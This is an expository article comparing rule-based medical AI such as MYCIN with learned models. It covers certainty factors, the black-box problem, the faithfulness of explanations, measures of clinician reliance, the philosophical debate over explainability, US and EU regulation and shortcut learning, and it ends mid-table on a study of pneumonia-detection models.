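# Rule-based and learned medical AI: transparency, the black-box problem and clinician trust

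## How rule-based and learned systems reach a medical answer

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as laboratory results, a scan or a written history, and returns a likely diagnosis, a level of risk or a suggested drug that a clinician would otherwise have to work out. Programmers have built such software in two main ways. A rule-based system applies if-then rules that people wrote, usually after long conversations with specialists. Developers build a learned system by fitting the adjustable numbers in a mathematical formula, called a model, to records of past patients or other data. The fitted numbers, rather than medical reasoning written by people, then determine the software's answer for the next patient.

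Rule-based programs dominated medical AI in the 1970s and 1980s, and hospitals still use them in software that warns of drug interactions. Most current systems are learned, including the ones that read X-rays and the chatbots that answer doctors' questions. The shift to learned systems brought the black-box problem. A doctor could have an early program display the rules behind its advice, but the makers of a large neural network cannot give a comparable account. With either type of system, the clinician remains responsible for the patient and has to decide whether to act on the advice. How each type processes a patient's data partly determines whether the missing account leads clinicians to reject good advice or accept bad advice, and whether showing them a substitute helps.

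### One rule in MYCIN

In 1972, researchers at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. A seriously ill patient may need treatment before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the doctor has to choose drugs based on partial evidence. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* divides the task into four decisions: which organisms are causing significant disease, what they probably are, which drugs might work, and which drug or combination is best.

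The program kept its medical knowledge in a knowledge base, and a separate part, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls the inference engine, applied it. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, asking specialists for everything they knew was useless because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The team instead went through difficult cases with them, pressed them to justify their questions and decisions, and wrote the answers down as rules. The specialists could then read and criticize the rules.

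In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives Rule 036: if the organism is gram-negative (a category based on a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength .6, that it is *Bacteroides*, a bacterium common in the gut.

The program worked backwards from a goal rather than waiting for the doctor to type in those three facts. To establish an organism's identity, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity, including rule 036, and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, which could bring in further rules. The program asked the doctor if its rules could not supply the fact, or immediately if a laboratory would report it, as with the stain. If the doctor did not know, the program skipped the rule.

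Every fact carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Doctors could attach one to their own answers. If the stain was certain (1.0), the rod shape fairly clear (.8) and the growth without oxygen only likely (.6), MYCIN took the lowest value, .6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplied it by the rule's own factor, also .6. It then recorded *Bacteroides* with a certainty factor of .36. The rule failed if any condition was at .2 or below. The team chose that cut-off by trial, to keep very weak evidence from setting off further questions.

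If *Bacteroides* was among the likely identities after the other rules had run, rule 060 listed the candidate drugs: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at .99, erythromycin at .57, and two others with lower numbers. In rules of this type, each number was the probability, estimated from samples at Stanford's hospital, that the drug would work against the organism in a laboratory test. The program then checked for reasons not to give the leading drug to the patient and looked for a drug that would cover several of the suspected organisms.

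### How the certainty factors combine

Few of the rules were certain, so MYCIN ran all the rules relevant to a question and pooled their results. For two supporting factors a and b, the pooled value is a + b(1 − a). With .4 and .6, that gives .4 + .6 × .6, or .76. The first rule covers .4 of the distance to certainty, and the second covers .6 of what remains. The order makes no difference, and the total can approach 1 but never exceed it.

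When one factor is positive and the other negative, the formula becomes (a + b) / (1 − min(|a|, |b|)), so .55 in favour and .5 against give .1. Two negative factors combine as two positive ones do, with the sign reversed. The division was added later to correct a flaw in MYCIN's original method, which totalled the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to .999, and a single contrary rule of .8 would then cut it to .199, just below the cut-off. With the division, the same evidence gives more than .99.

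Being able to check these calculations by hand does not make them sound. Ten rules with factors of only .1 each, all supporting the same hypothesis, combine to about .65. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that this method assumes independent evidence, meaning that once one knows whether the hypothesis is true, learning one clue should not change the probability of another. Fever and chills violate that assumption because they tend to occur together whatever the organism. The factors also mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to miss. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that the rule on burned patients favoured *Pseudomonas* over other possible organisms partly because that infection is so often fatal. A reader cannot tell how much each consideration contributed to that rule's factor.

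### WHY and HOW

During a consultation, MYCIN kept a history tree, a record of each goal, the rules it had tried, and the reason for any failure. The explanation commands drew on that record. They began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Edward Shortliffe, who wrote the first version of the program, added a command to display the current rule. His colleague Randall Davis turned it into WHY and added HOW.

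*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A doctor who types WHY sees rule 037. The program has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again shows the rule that uses the family to work out the exact organism. Typing HOW shows where an established fact came from. The oxygen finding came from rule 027, with a certainty factor of .8, and the doctor supplied the stain result in answer to question 11.

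Doctors could also type questions in simple English. In one example, the program lists its running total for *E. coli* as .47, .55 and then .74 as three rules take effect. A reader can work out from the pooling formula that the last rule contributed about .42. The program could also explain why it had not drawn a particular conclusion. It had set streptococcus aside, for instance, because the relevant rule requires a round bacterium and this one was a rod.

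Such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows the rule that actually produced the answer. MYCIN's drug-selection step began as ordinary program code, however, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that the system could not at first justify a choice of drug in the way it justified a diagnosis. A faithful explanation may still leave out the medical reasoning behind a rule, because, as William Clancey of the MYCIN team argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules rest on models of disease that they do not state.

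### Fitting a model to data

A small regression is the easiest learned system to understand. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the chance that a feverish patient has bacteria in the blood, using three inputs: age, temperature, and whether blood pressure is low. The developers collect past patients whose blood-test results they know and fit a formula to them. With invented numbers, the result might be:

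score = −5 + 0.03 × age + 0.8 × (degrees above 37 °C) + 1.2 if blood pressure is low

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts the score to a probability. A 60-year-old at 39 °C with low blood pressure scores −0.4, which gives a probability of about 40%. If the same patient had normal blood pressure, the score would be −1.6 and the probability about 17%.

A computer, rather than a specialist, set the weight of 1.2 for low blood pressure. It started from arbitrary weights, compared the resulting predictions with what had happened to the past patients, and kept adjusting the weights until the mismatch stopped shrinking. Anyone can still see from this weight that low blood pressure multiplies the odds by about 3.3, whatever the other two inputs are. It is less clear why the weight is 1.2. It might reflect biology, or it might reflect which patients the hospital's doctors had chosen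 to test.

A network that reads X-rays works on the same principle at a much larger scale. The picture enters as a grid of brightness values, about 50,000 for a small image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches them. In practice this tends to pick out edges and simple textures. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers, usually with negative values reset to zero along the way. The last layer produces a number that developers treat as the probability of, say, pneumonia. To fit the network, they run labelled X-rays through it, and an algorithm calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. The algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the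 next batch of images.

The finished network may have tens of millions of weights. Its developers can print every one of them, but a weight of 0.013 in the thirtieth layer means nothing apart from the others, and no line in the printout corresponds to "fluid at the base of the left lung". Such a network is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A hospital may own a complete copy of a network and still have a black box in this sense, whereas a three-line formula that a company refuses to publish is only secret. Researchers have learned to trace parts of these computations, but they have no record of a large network's reasoning as complete as MYCIN's history tree.

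Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of weights or more. Developers fit them to an enormous body of writing so that they predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When asked about a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, a model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it, and repeats. It may well arrive at *Bacteroides* because that name and description often appear together in medical writing, but it has no equivalent of rule 036 that anyone could look up.

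A language model will also give fluent reasons for its answer, but it generates them by the same process that produced the answer, whereas MYCIN showed a stored rule when a doctor typed WHY. The model's explanation can be medically sound and still omit the decisive factor, which might have been the order in which the question listed the options. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can influence the answer because each new word depends on the text so far. The written reasoning is still a partial record at best, because most of the computation behind each word is not written out.

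All of these models depend on new patients resembling those in the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients, equipment or practices in that data and those where the model is used, for example when a hospital uses a model fitted to adult X-rays to detect pneumonia in children. Rules can also become inaccurate when conditions change. MYCIN's drug figures came from Stanford, so a hospital with more resistant bacteria would have needed its own. Someone there could have found the relevant line and changed the number, whereas an image network has no such line and its developers would have to refit it on new data.

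### Readable rules, unreadable rules

Whether anyone can follow a system's reasoning is a separate question from who wrote it down. The Framingham risk score, which estimates a person's chance of heart disease over ten years, is strictly speaking a learned system, because statisticians fitted it to data on residents of a Massachusetts town. But doctors have used it as a table of points that they can add up by hand.

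Rules become harder to follow as their number grows. MYCIN had 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Scott and colleagues show the program's reply to a question about how it had used a single fact, one organism's need for oxygen. Three rules had used the fact, five others had failed because of it, and nine more would have used it had they not failed for other reasons. Each of those seventeen rules is a few lines of English, but working out their combined effect is much harder. Small editorial choices can also change the outcome. If an author splits a rule of the form "if A or B or C", with a factor of .5, into three rules with the same factor, the pooled result rises from .5 to .875 when all three conditions hold.

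MYCIN stayed manageable because its commands showed one path at a time. A rule-based system with thousands of rules by many authors may be opaque to any reader as a whole, even if every rule in it is plain. Learned systems can be transparent, but the problem in current medicine is that the most widely discussed ones, image networks and language models, are opaque.

### What developers show in place of the reasoning

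Developers often attach an explanation to an opaque system, meaning anything shown with an answer to say why the system gave it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) separates feature-based explanations from example-based ones. A feature-based explanation shows which inputs influenced the answer, such as low blood pressure and age in the regression above. For images, it takes the form of a heat map, which colours the regions calculated to have most influenced the output. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as earlier moles with their biopsy results. Language models add written reasons for the answer and may also cite sources, such as a treatment guideline, that the reader can check.

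Unlike MYCIN's rules, a learned system's explanations are not the computation that produced its answer, so each may be faithful to that computation or merely plausible. For example, a cited guideline can be real and support the advice even if the system didn't use it to produce that advice.

### Trust, reliance and how to count them

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A radiologist who rates a fracture detector six out of seven has expressed trust. She relies on it when she changes her report to match its output. A doctor at the end of a night shift may rely on software he distrusts because checking its output would take too long.

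Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis of a clot in the lung because the program suggested pneumonia. Researchers call it automation bias when the cause is uncritical acceptance. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as when a dermatologist dismisses a correct melanoma warning and sends the patient home. These terms are not used consistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, compares several schemes. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

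Counting avoids some of this. The clinician gives an answer, sees the system's advice, and answers again. Suppose a doctor does this for 100 chest X-rays, deciding each time whether pneumonia is present. The doctor's first answer matches the advice in 70 cases. The other 30 might divide as follows.

| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | Doctor's final answer | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
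| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Accepts right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Resists wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Over-reliance |

The acceptance rate for right advice is how often the doctor switched when the doctor was first wrong and the system was right, which happened in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. The resistance rate for wrong advice is how often the doctor held firm when the doctor was first right and the system was wrong, which happened in 7 of 10 cases, or 70%. The formulas come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023) and appear in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) under the names relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

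Neither rate means much alone. A doctor who always follows the system scores 100% on acceptance and 0% on resistance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If the doctor in the table keeps the same answer wherever the system agrees with it, the advice adds twelve correct readings and loses three, a net gain of nine. If the same doctor always followed the system, the advice would add twenty and lose ten, a net gain of ten. The doctor would then be slightly more accurate overall, despite accepting every wrong answer the system gave.

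Calculating both rates also requires an answer given before the advice appeared. An experimenter can insist on one, but in a clinic where the software's marks are already on the scan when the radiologist opens it, nobody knows what she would have concluded unaided, so neither rate can be calculated.

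## Arguments over whether clinicians must understand the system

Doctors could ask MYCIN for the rule behind a piece of advice, which they cannot do with an image network. Philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about how much this matters. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring clinical AI to be explainable, and found no consensus and no movement towards one over the six years the publications span. On one side, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice). On the other, the philosopher Alex John London ranks accuracy above explanation. Blackman and Veerapen object that many arguments for explainability assume a system that decides alone, or a doctor with no other information, whereas most of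 these systems advise a clinician who can also examine the patient.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the strictest position. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. An interpretable model here is usually a learned system simple enough for people to follow, like the three-input fever formula.

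Patients would lose little under the proposal if readable models were usually as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they often are when the data form a table of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models let her team find and correct mistakes in the data, which significantly improved the predictions.

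Rudin also argues that developers cannot make a black box acceptable by attaching an explanation to it. A perfectly faithful explanation would compute the same thing as the model, so a hospital could discard the model and keep the explanation. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes the model for one patient in ten, and the doctor cannot tell which patients those are. Heat maps also show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin prints two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

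Her last point is that people using an opaque system may not know which facts it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges probably do not know that. Similarly, if a patient stopped taking a drug last week, a doctor using an opaque risk score cannot tell whether it already reflects the change, so the doctor does not know how much to adjust the score.

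These arguments are most persuasive for tables of measurements. A single brightness value in an X-ray means nothing on its own, and Rudin accepts that deep networks have major advantages with images. She maintains that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but this is a weaker claim than the one she makes about tables.

### Caruana's pneumonia patients

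*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example in this debate, a project from the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the type of formula used in the fever example. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

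The researchers were also testing a program that derived if-then rules from the same kind of data. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference account of the project, the team showed the doctors the rule at the next meeting, and the doctors decided after some thought that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that fewer of them died. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low risk, they would lose the treatment that had lowered it.

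Nobody saw the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too, and they chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have removed the asthma effect from a network, for instance by refitting it without the asthma patients, but they worried more about patterns that no one had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective.

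Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that people could read. Each fact has its own curve showing how much each value adds to or subtracts from a risk score, and ten more terms cover pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. The total converts to a probability as in the fever formula. A temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, and each point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods.

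Asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model as well, but here an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that it raised the risk. The curves also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, perhaps for the same reason, and the 1990s study had not recognised either problem. That is good evidence for Rudin's view that readability exposes errors, though it also shows that errors can go unnoticed in a readable model until someone asks about them. They are harder to find in a larger model. The paper's second model, which predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six largest contributions for each of three patients.

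### The reasons MYCIN's rules left out

The doctors had to supply the medical explanation for the asthma rule themselves, and readers of MYCIN's rules often had to do the same. Clancey discovered this while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using those rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule does not mention that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who sees the rule learns which step MYCIN took but not the medical reason for it.

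In another example, MYCIN is considering a patient with bacterial meningitis before any laboratory result can identify the organism. If the patient takes corticosteroids, rule 543 suggests *E. coli* at .4 and *Klebsiella* at .2. Steroids matter here because they weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of this explanation, so a student could not get it by typing WHY.

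*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that experts can break a rule in a difficult case because they can reason about its justification. For example, doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children because it can stain their teeth. A doctor who knows this reason might still give the drug to a child with a life-threatening infection that no safer drug would treat. Someone who knows only the rule would have no basis for deciding whether to make that exception.

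Some features of a MYCIN consultation had no medical reason. The system tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so the order of entry alone could make it ask about alcoholism before steroids. Some rules need little justification. For Rule 036, Clancey thinks it is enough to say that the rule identifies *Bacteroides* by its properties.

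Clancey also reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did give reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively enough that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. This weakens the contrast between opaque software and transparent human experts, as London's argument requires.

### London's case for proven accuracy

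London argues that medicine knows too little about causes to insist on explanations. Doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders and paracetamol for pain without fully understanding how either drug works, because experience and trials have shown that they do. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. For decades surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations were as effective. London concludes that careful testing is a better basis for trust than an account of the mechanism, and that the same standard should apply to software.

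On this view, preferring a readable model can lead to deaths. If a readable model finds 85 of 100 cancers and a black box finds 90 with no more false alarms, a hospital that insists on the readable one misses five more cancers. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute critics' description of such a preference as a "lethal prejudice". London still argues that regulators should restrict a system to the specific tasks on which developers have tested it, and that the testing should include trials against ordinary care and continue after the system goes into use.

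London reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana, arguing that the model correctly estimated patients' risk of death given the care they usually received, and that the mistake would be using that estimate to decide who needs care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepting that the original model is right for an insurer and needs repair only before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

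But the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the mistake. Developers normally set aside some patients' records and check the model's predictions on them, and in this dataset the asthma patients they set aside had also received intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have scored better than one that did not. A trial in which the model decided who went home might have exposed the problem, but it would have put patients at risk. Reading the rule at a meeting exposed it without that risk. London's position is defensible only if "tested" means tested on the decision the hospital will make.

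The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. One rebuttal that Blackman and Veerapen collected is that distribution shift may prevent a model's trial results from carrying over even to another hospital in the same city. Another is that a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she is weighing, so she can notice when a patient is much older than anyone in the trials and hold back.

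Hatherley and colleagues reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this preference already gives designers a reason to build one. A system's greater accuracy does not help patients if doctors disregard its advice, and only studies of clinicians can establish whether they do.

### Durán and Jongsma's reliable process

London's argument leaves open what would justify a doctor in believing a particular output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a theory they call computational reliabilism, under which a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, an imaginary program calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable, even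 if none of them can follow the calculation.

They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- developers have checked the program's output against known solutions and experimental data
- its results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model
- similar programs have a record of success or failure
- experts in the field have judged it sound

Durán and Jongsma prefer such evidence to explanations because they think explanations lead to a regress. If a second algorithm produces a heat map to show how the first one works, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the second describes the first correctly, and the second may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against after-the-fact explanations, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal. The curves in the pneumonia model are the model itself, so no second algorithm is needed to explain it.

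A doctor who is justified in believing a system's output must still decide how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable system warning that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the warning and are putting safety first. Opaque software can also conceal choices of this kind. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, a system recommends a course of chemotherapy, but neither doctor nor patient can find out what assumptions about pain or the value of a longer life went into the recommendation.

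Véliz and colleagues add that a reliable system can become unreliable. In their example, people in one postcode live near a toxic factory, and a system correctly treats doubtful scans from that area as signs of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the system still diagnoses severe disease. Some patients have tumours removed that would never have harmed them, and because they recover, it is hard to see that the surgery was unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

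*Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends the pair's theory as a framework to which others can add further evidence, such as a measure of how uncertain each output is. It also says that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. This is a substantial concession, because a doctor who has to judge whether an output is reasonable for a particular patient needs something to check it against, in addition to the program's track record.

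### The charge of false reassurance

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods do not give a doctor an understanding of how a system reached a particular result. Suppose a heat map highlights the lower left lung on an X-ray that a network has labelled as pneumonia. The area contains many things, including the edge of the heart and possibly a patch of fluid. The map does not show which of them the network responded to, or how. The doctor assumes that it responded to whatever she would have looked for herself, and so believes that it reasons as she does.

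Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues made a related argument the same year. As HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports, they distinguish a model that is itself readable from a readable function fitted to imitate a black box. In the second case the black box still makes the decisions, so a doctor who studies the imitation is studying something that did not determine her patient's result. Both groups would put more effort into testing whether systems are safe and effective. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, go further and propose that qualified experts certify how systems perform, in place of explaining black boxes after the fact.

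Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. An accurate explanation of the 1990s pneumonia predictions would have listed asthma as a reason for low risk, and a hurried doctor could have mistaken that for a medical finding.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box's reasoning, but argues that they can still improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinician and system more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Whether clinicians become more accurate has to be tested, and an explanation could improve their accuracy while describing the model poorly. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests the more practical aim of showing physicians which factors were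 crucial to an output so that they can evaluate the conclusion themselves.

### Whether an explanation makes checking cheaper

That aim implies a test for any explanation. A busy doctor can accept the system's advice, ignore it or check it. Checking takes time, so she is likely to do it only when the mistake she might catch seems worth the effort. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues for the view that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking take less effort.

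If software warns that a drug dose is too high and points to this morning's kidney result, the doctor can look up that one number and decide. A mark on an X-ray showing a possible hairline fracture may work equally well, because a break is often easy to see once someone has pointed to it. Highlighting half a lung saves the doctor almost no work, since she still has to read that half. Fluent paragraphs about a diagnosis could even make checking take longer, because they add claims that also need to be checked.

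On this view, whether an explanation must be faithful to the system's reasoning depends on its purpose. A correctly cited guideline helps a doctor check a recommendation whether or not the system used the guideline. But an unfaithful explanation is useless to a developer looking for hidden errors like the asthma pattern, even if it is easy to verify.

An explanation that persuades without making the advice easier to check tends to increase agreement with both right and wrong advice. An invented example shows when this does harm. A clinician answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Alone, she would get 80% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Without explanations, she accepts 40% of right advice and resists 90% of wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 80% of right advice and resists 40% of wrong advice.

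If the system is right 90% of the time, it will be right in 180 of the 200 cases she first gets wrong, and the explanations lead her to accept its correction in 72 more of those 180 than she would without them. It will be wrong in 80 of the 800 cases she first gets right, and the explanations lead her to change 40 correct answers to wrong ones. Now suppose that distribution shift cuts the system's accuracy to 60% while the explanations remain as convincing as before.

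| | System right 90% of the time | System right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first wrong, system right | 180 | 120 |
| Correct answers gained through explanations | 72 | 48 |
| Clinician first right, system wrong | 80 | 320 |
| Correct answers lost through explanations | 40 | 160 |
| Net effect of explanations | +32 | −112 |
| Final correct answers without explanations | 864 | 816 |
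| Final correct answers with explanations | 896 | 704 |

With the weaker system and its explanations, the clinician gets 704 answers right, fewer than the 800 she would get with no system. The explanations make no net difference to her number of correct answers when the system is right about 83% of the time. Their effect also depends on her own skill. If she were right 90% of the time unaided, the same explanations would leave her with nine fewer correct answers even with the better system, because she would have more correct answers to lose.

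Suppose instead that the explanations made checking easier, raising acceptance by the same 40 points and resistance by 10. They would then add 80 correct answers with either system. With the better system, 72 would come from accepted corrections and 8 from errors she caught. With the weaker one, the figures would be 48 and 32.

The example is simpler than clinical practice. Cases that are hard for doctors are often hard for software too, which leaves fewer disagreements for an explanation to influence, and a doctor might lose confidence after seeing the weaker system fail a few times. Still, an explanation can remain just as persuasive when the system's accuracy falls. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* notes that people often turn to explanations to restore confidence in models that unfamiliar conditions have made unstable, which is the situation in the right-hand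 column.

### What American and European law require

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted certain decision software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, even if it provides a clear explanation.

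Software that fails these conditions is still legal, but it remains a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Many makers meet that requirement by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the United States, then, software may avoid device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations, and an opaque system may still reach patients on evidence about its performance, roughly as London would wish. Neither route requires the maker to show that no readable model does as well, which is Rudin's test.

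The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, and it issued the current version in January 2026. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, including its logic or methods, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data came from patients like hers, and whether any of her patient's information is missing. These descriptions do not trace the computation as MYCIN did. The FDA also doubts that a doctor facing a time-critical decision can review anything independently, which is another form of the argument about the effort of checking. The new version is looser than the 2022 version in one respect. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the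 software meets the other conditions.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 13 requires providers to make such a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe, but only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain an output. A provider can therefore comply without giving a reason for each result, and the article does not prohibit black boxes.

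Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Awareness may not be enough, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still have no quick way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

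Under the original Act, these duties would have applied to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028, so as of December 2026 neither article yet binds device makers.

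## Tests of learned models on unfamiliar patients

London would base doctors' trust in an opaque system on its test results, so it matters a great deal which patients the developers test it on. Developers usually test a model on records set aside from the hospital that supplied the training data. External validation uses data from places or periods not used to build the model, and the results are often worse. One common reason is that the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being medically relevant.

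### How a model learns a shortcut

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints PORTABLE in the corner of the film. Pneumonia is much more common among these patients than among those who walk to the radiology department. Training adjusts a model's weights only to reduce its error, whether those weights respond to the lungs or to the printed word. The word looks the same on every film from the portable machine, while pneumonia is a hazy patch that varies in shape and position. Weights that detect the word therefore reduce the error quickly, and less error remains to change the weights that respond to the lungs.

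A model can learn to use a word that appears on some chest X-rays to predict pneumonia. It will still score well on the films its developers held back for testing, because those came from the same machines as the training films and the word predicts pneumonia there too. The model will overestimate most patients' risk at a hospital where every film carries the word, and it will miss cases at a hospital where none does.

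A specialist would never have written the rule "if the film is marked PORTABLE, there is evidence of pneumonia", and anyone checking a list of rules would have questioned it. In a network, the same association is spread over many unlabeled weights. Someone has to suspect that the network is using the letters and then test this, for instance by covering them and running the film through the network again.

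Rule-based systems also fail on unfamiliar patients. If a patient had an organism that MYCIN's rules did not cover, the program might find no applicable rule and reach no conclusion. It could also apply a rule where it shouldn't, such as one based on Stanford drug figures in a hospital with more resistant bacteria, without warning the doctor. But a doctor who noticed the bad advice could use the HOW command to find the rule responsible.

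### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well neural networks trained on X-rays from some hospitals work on X-rays from others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and measured the performance of each by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

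| Training films | New films from the same source | Films from the other hospital | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|
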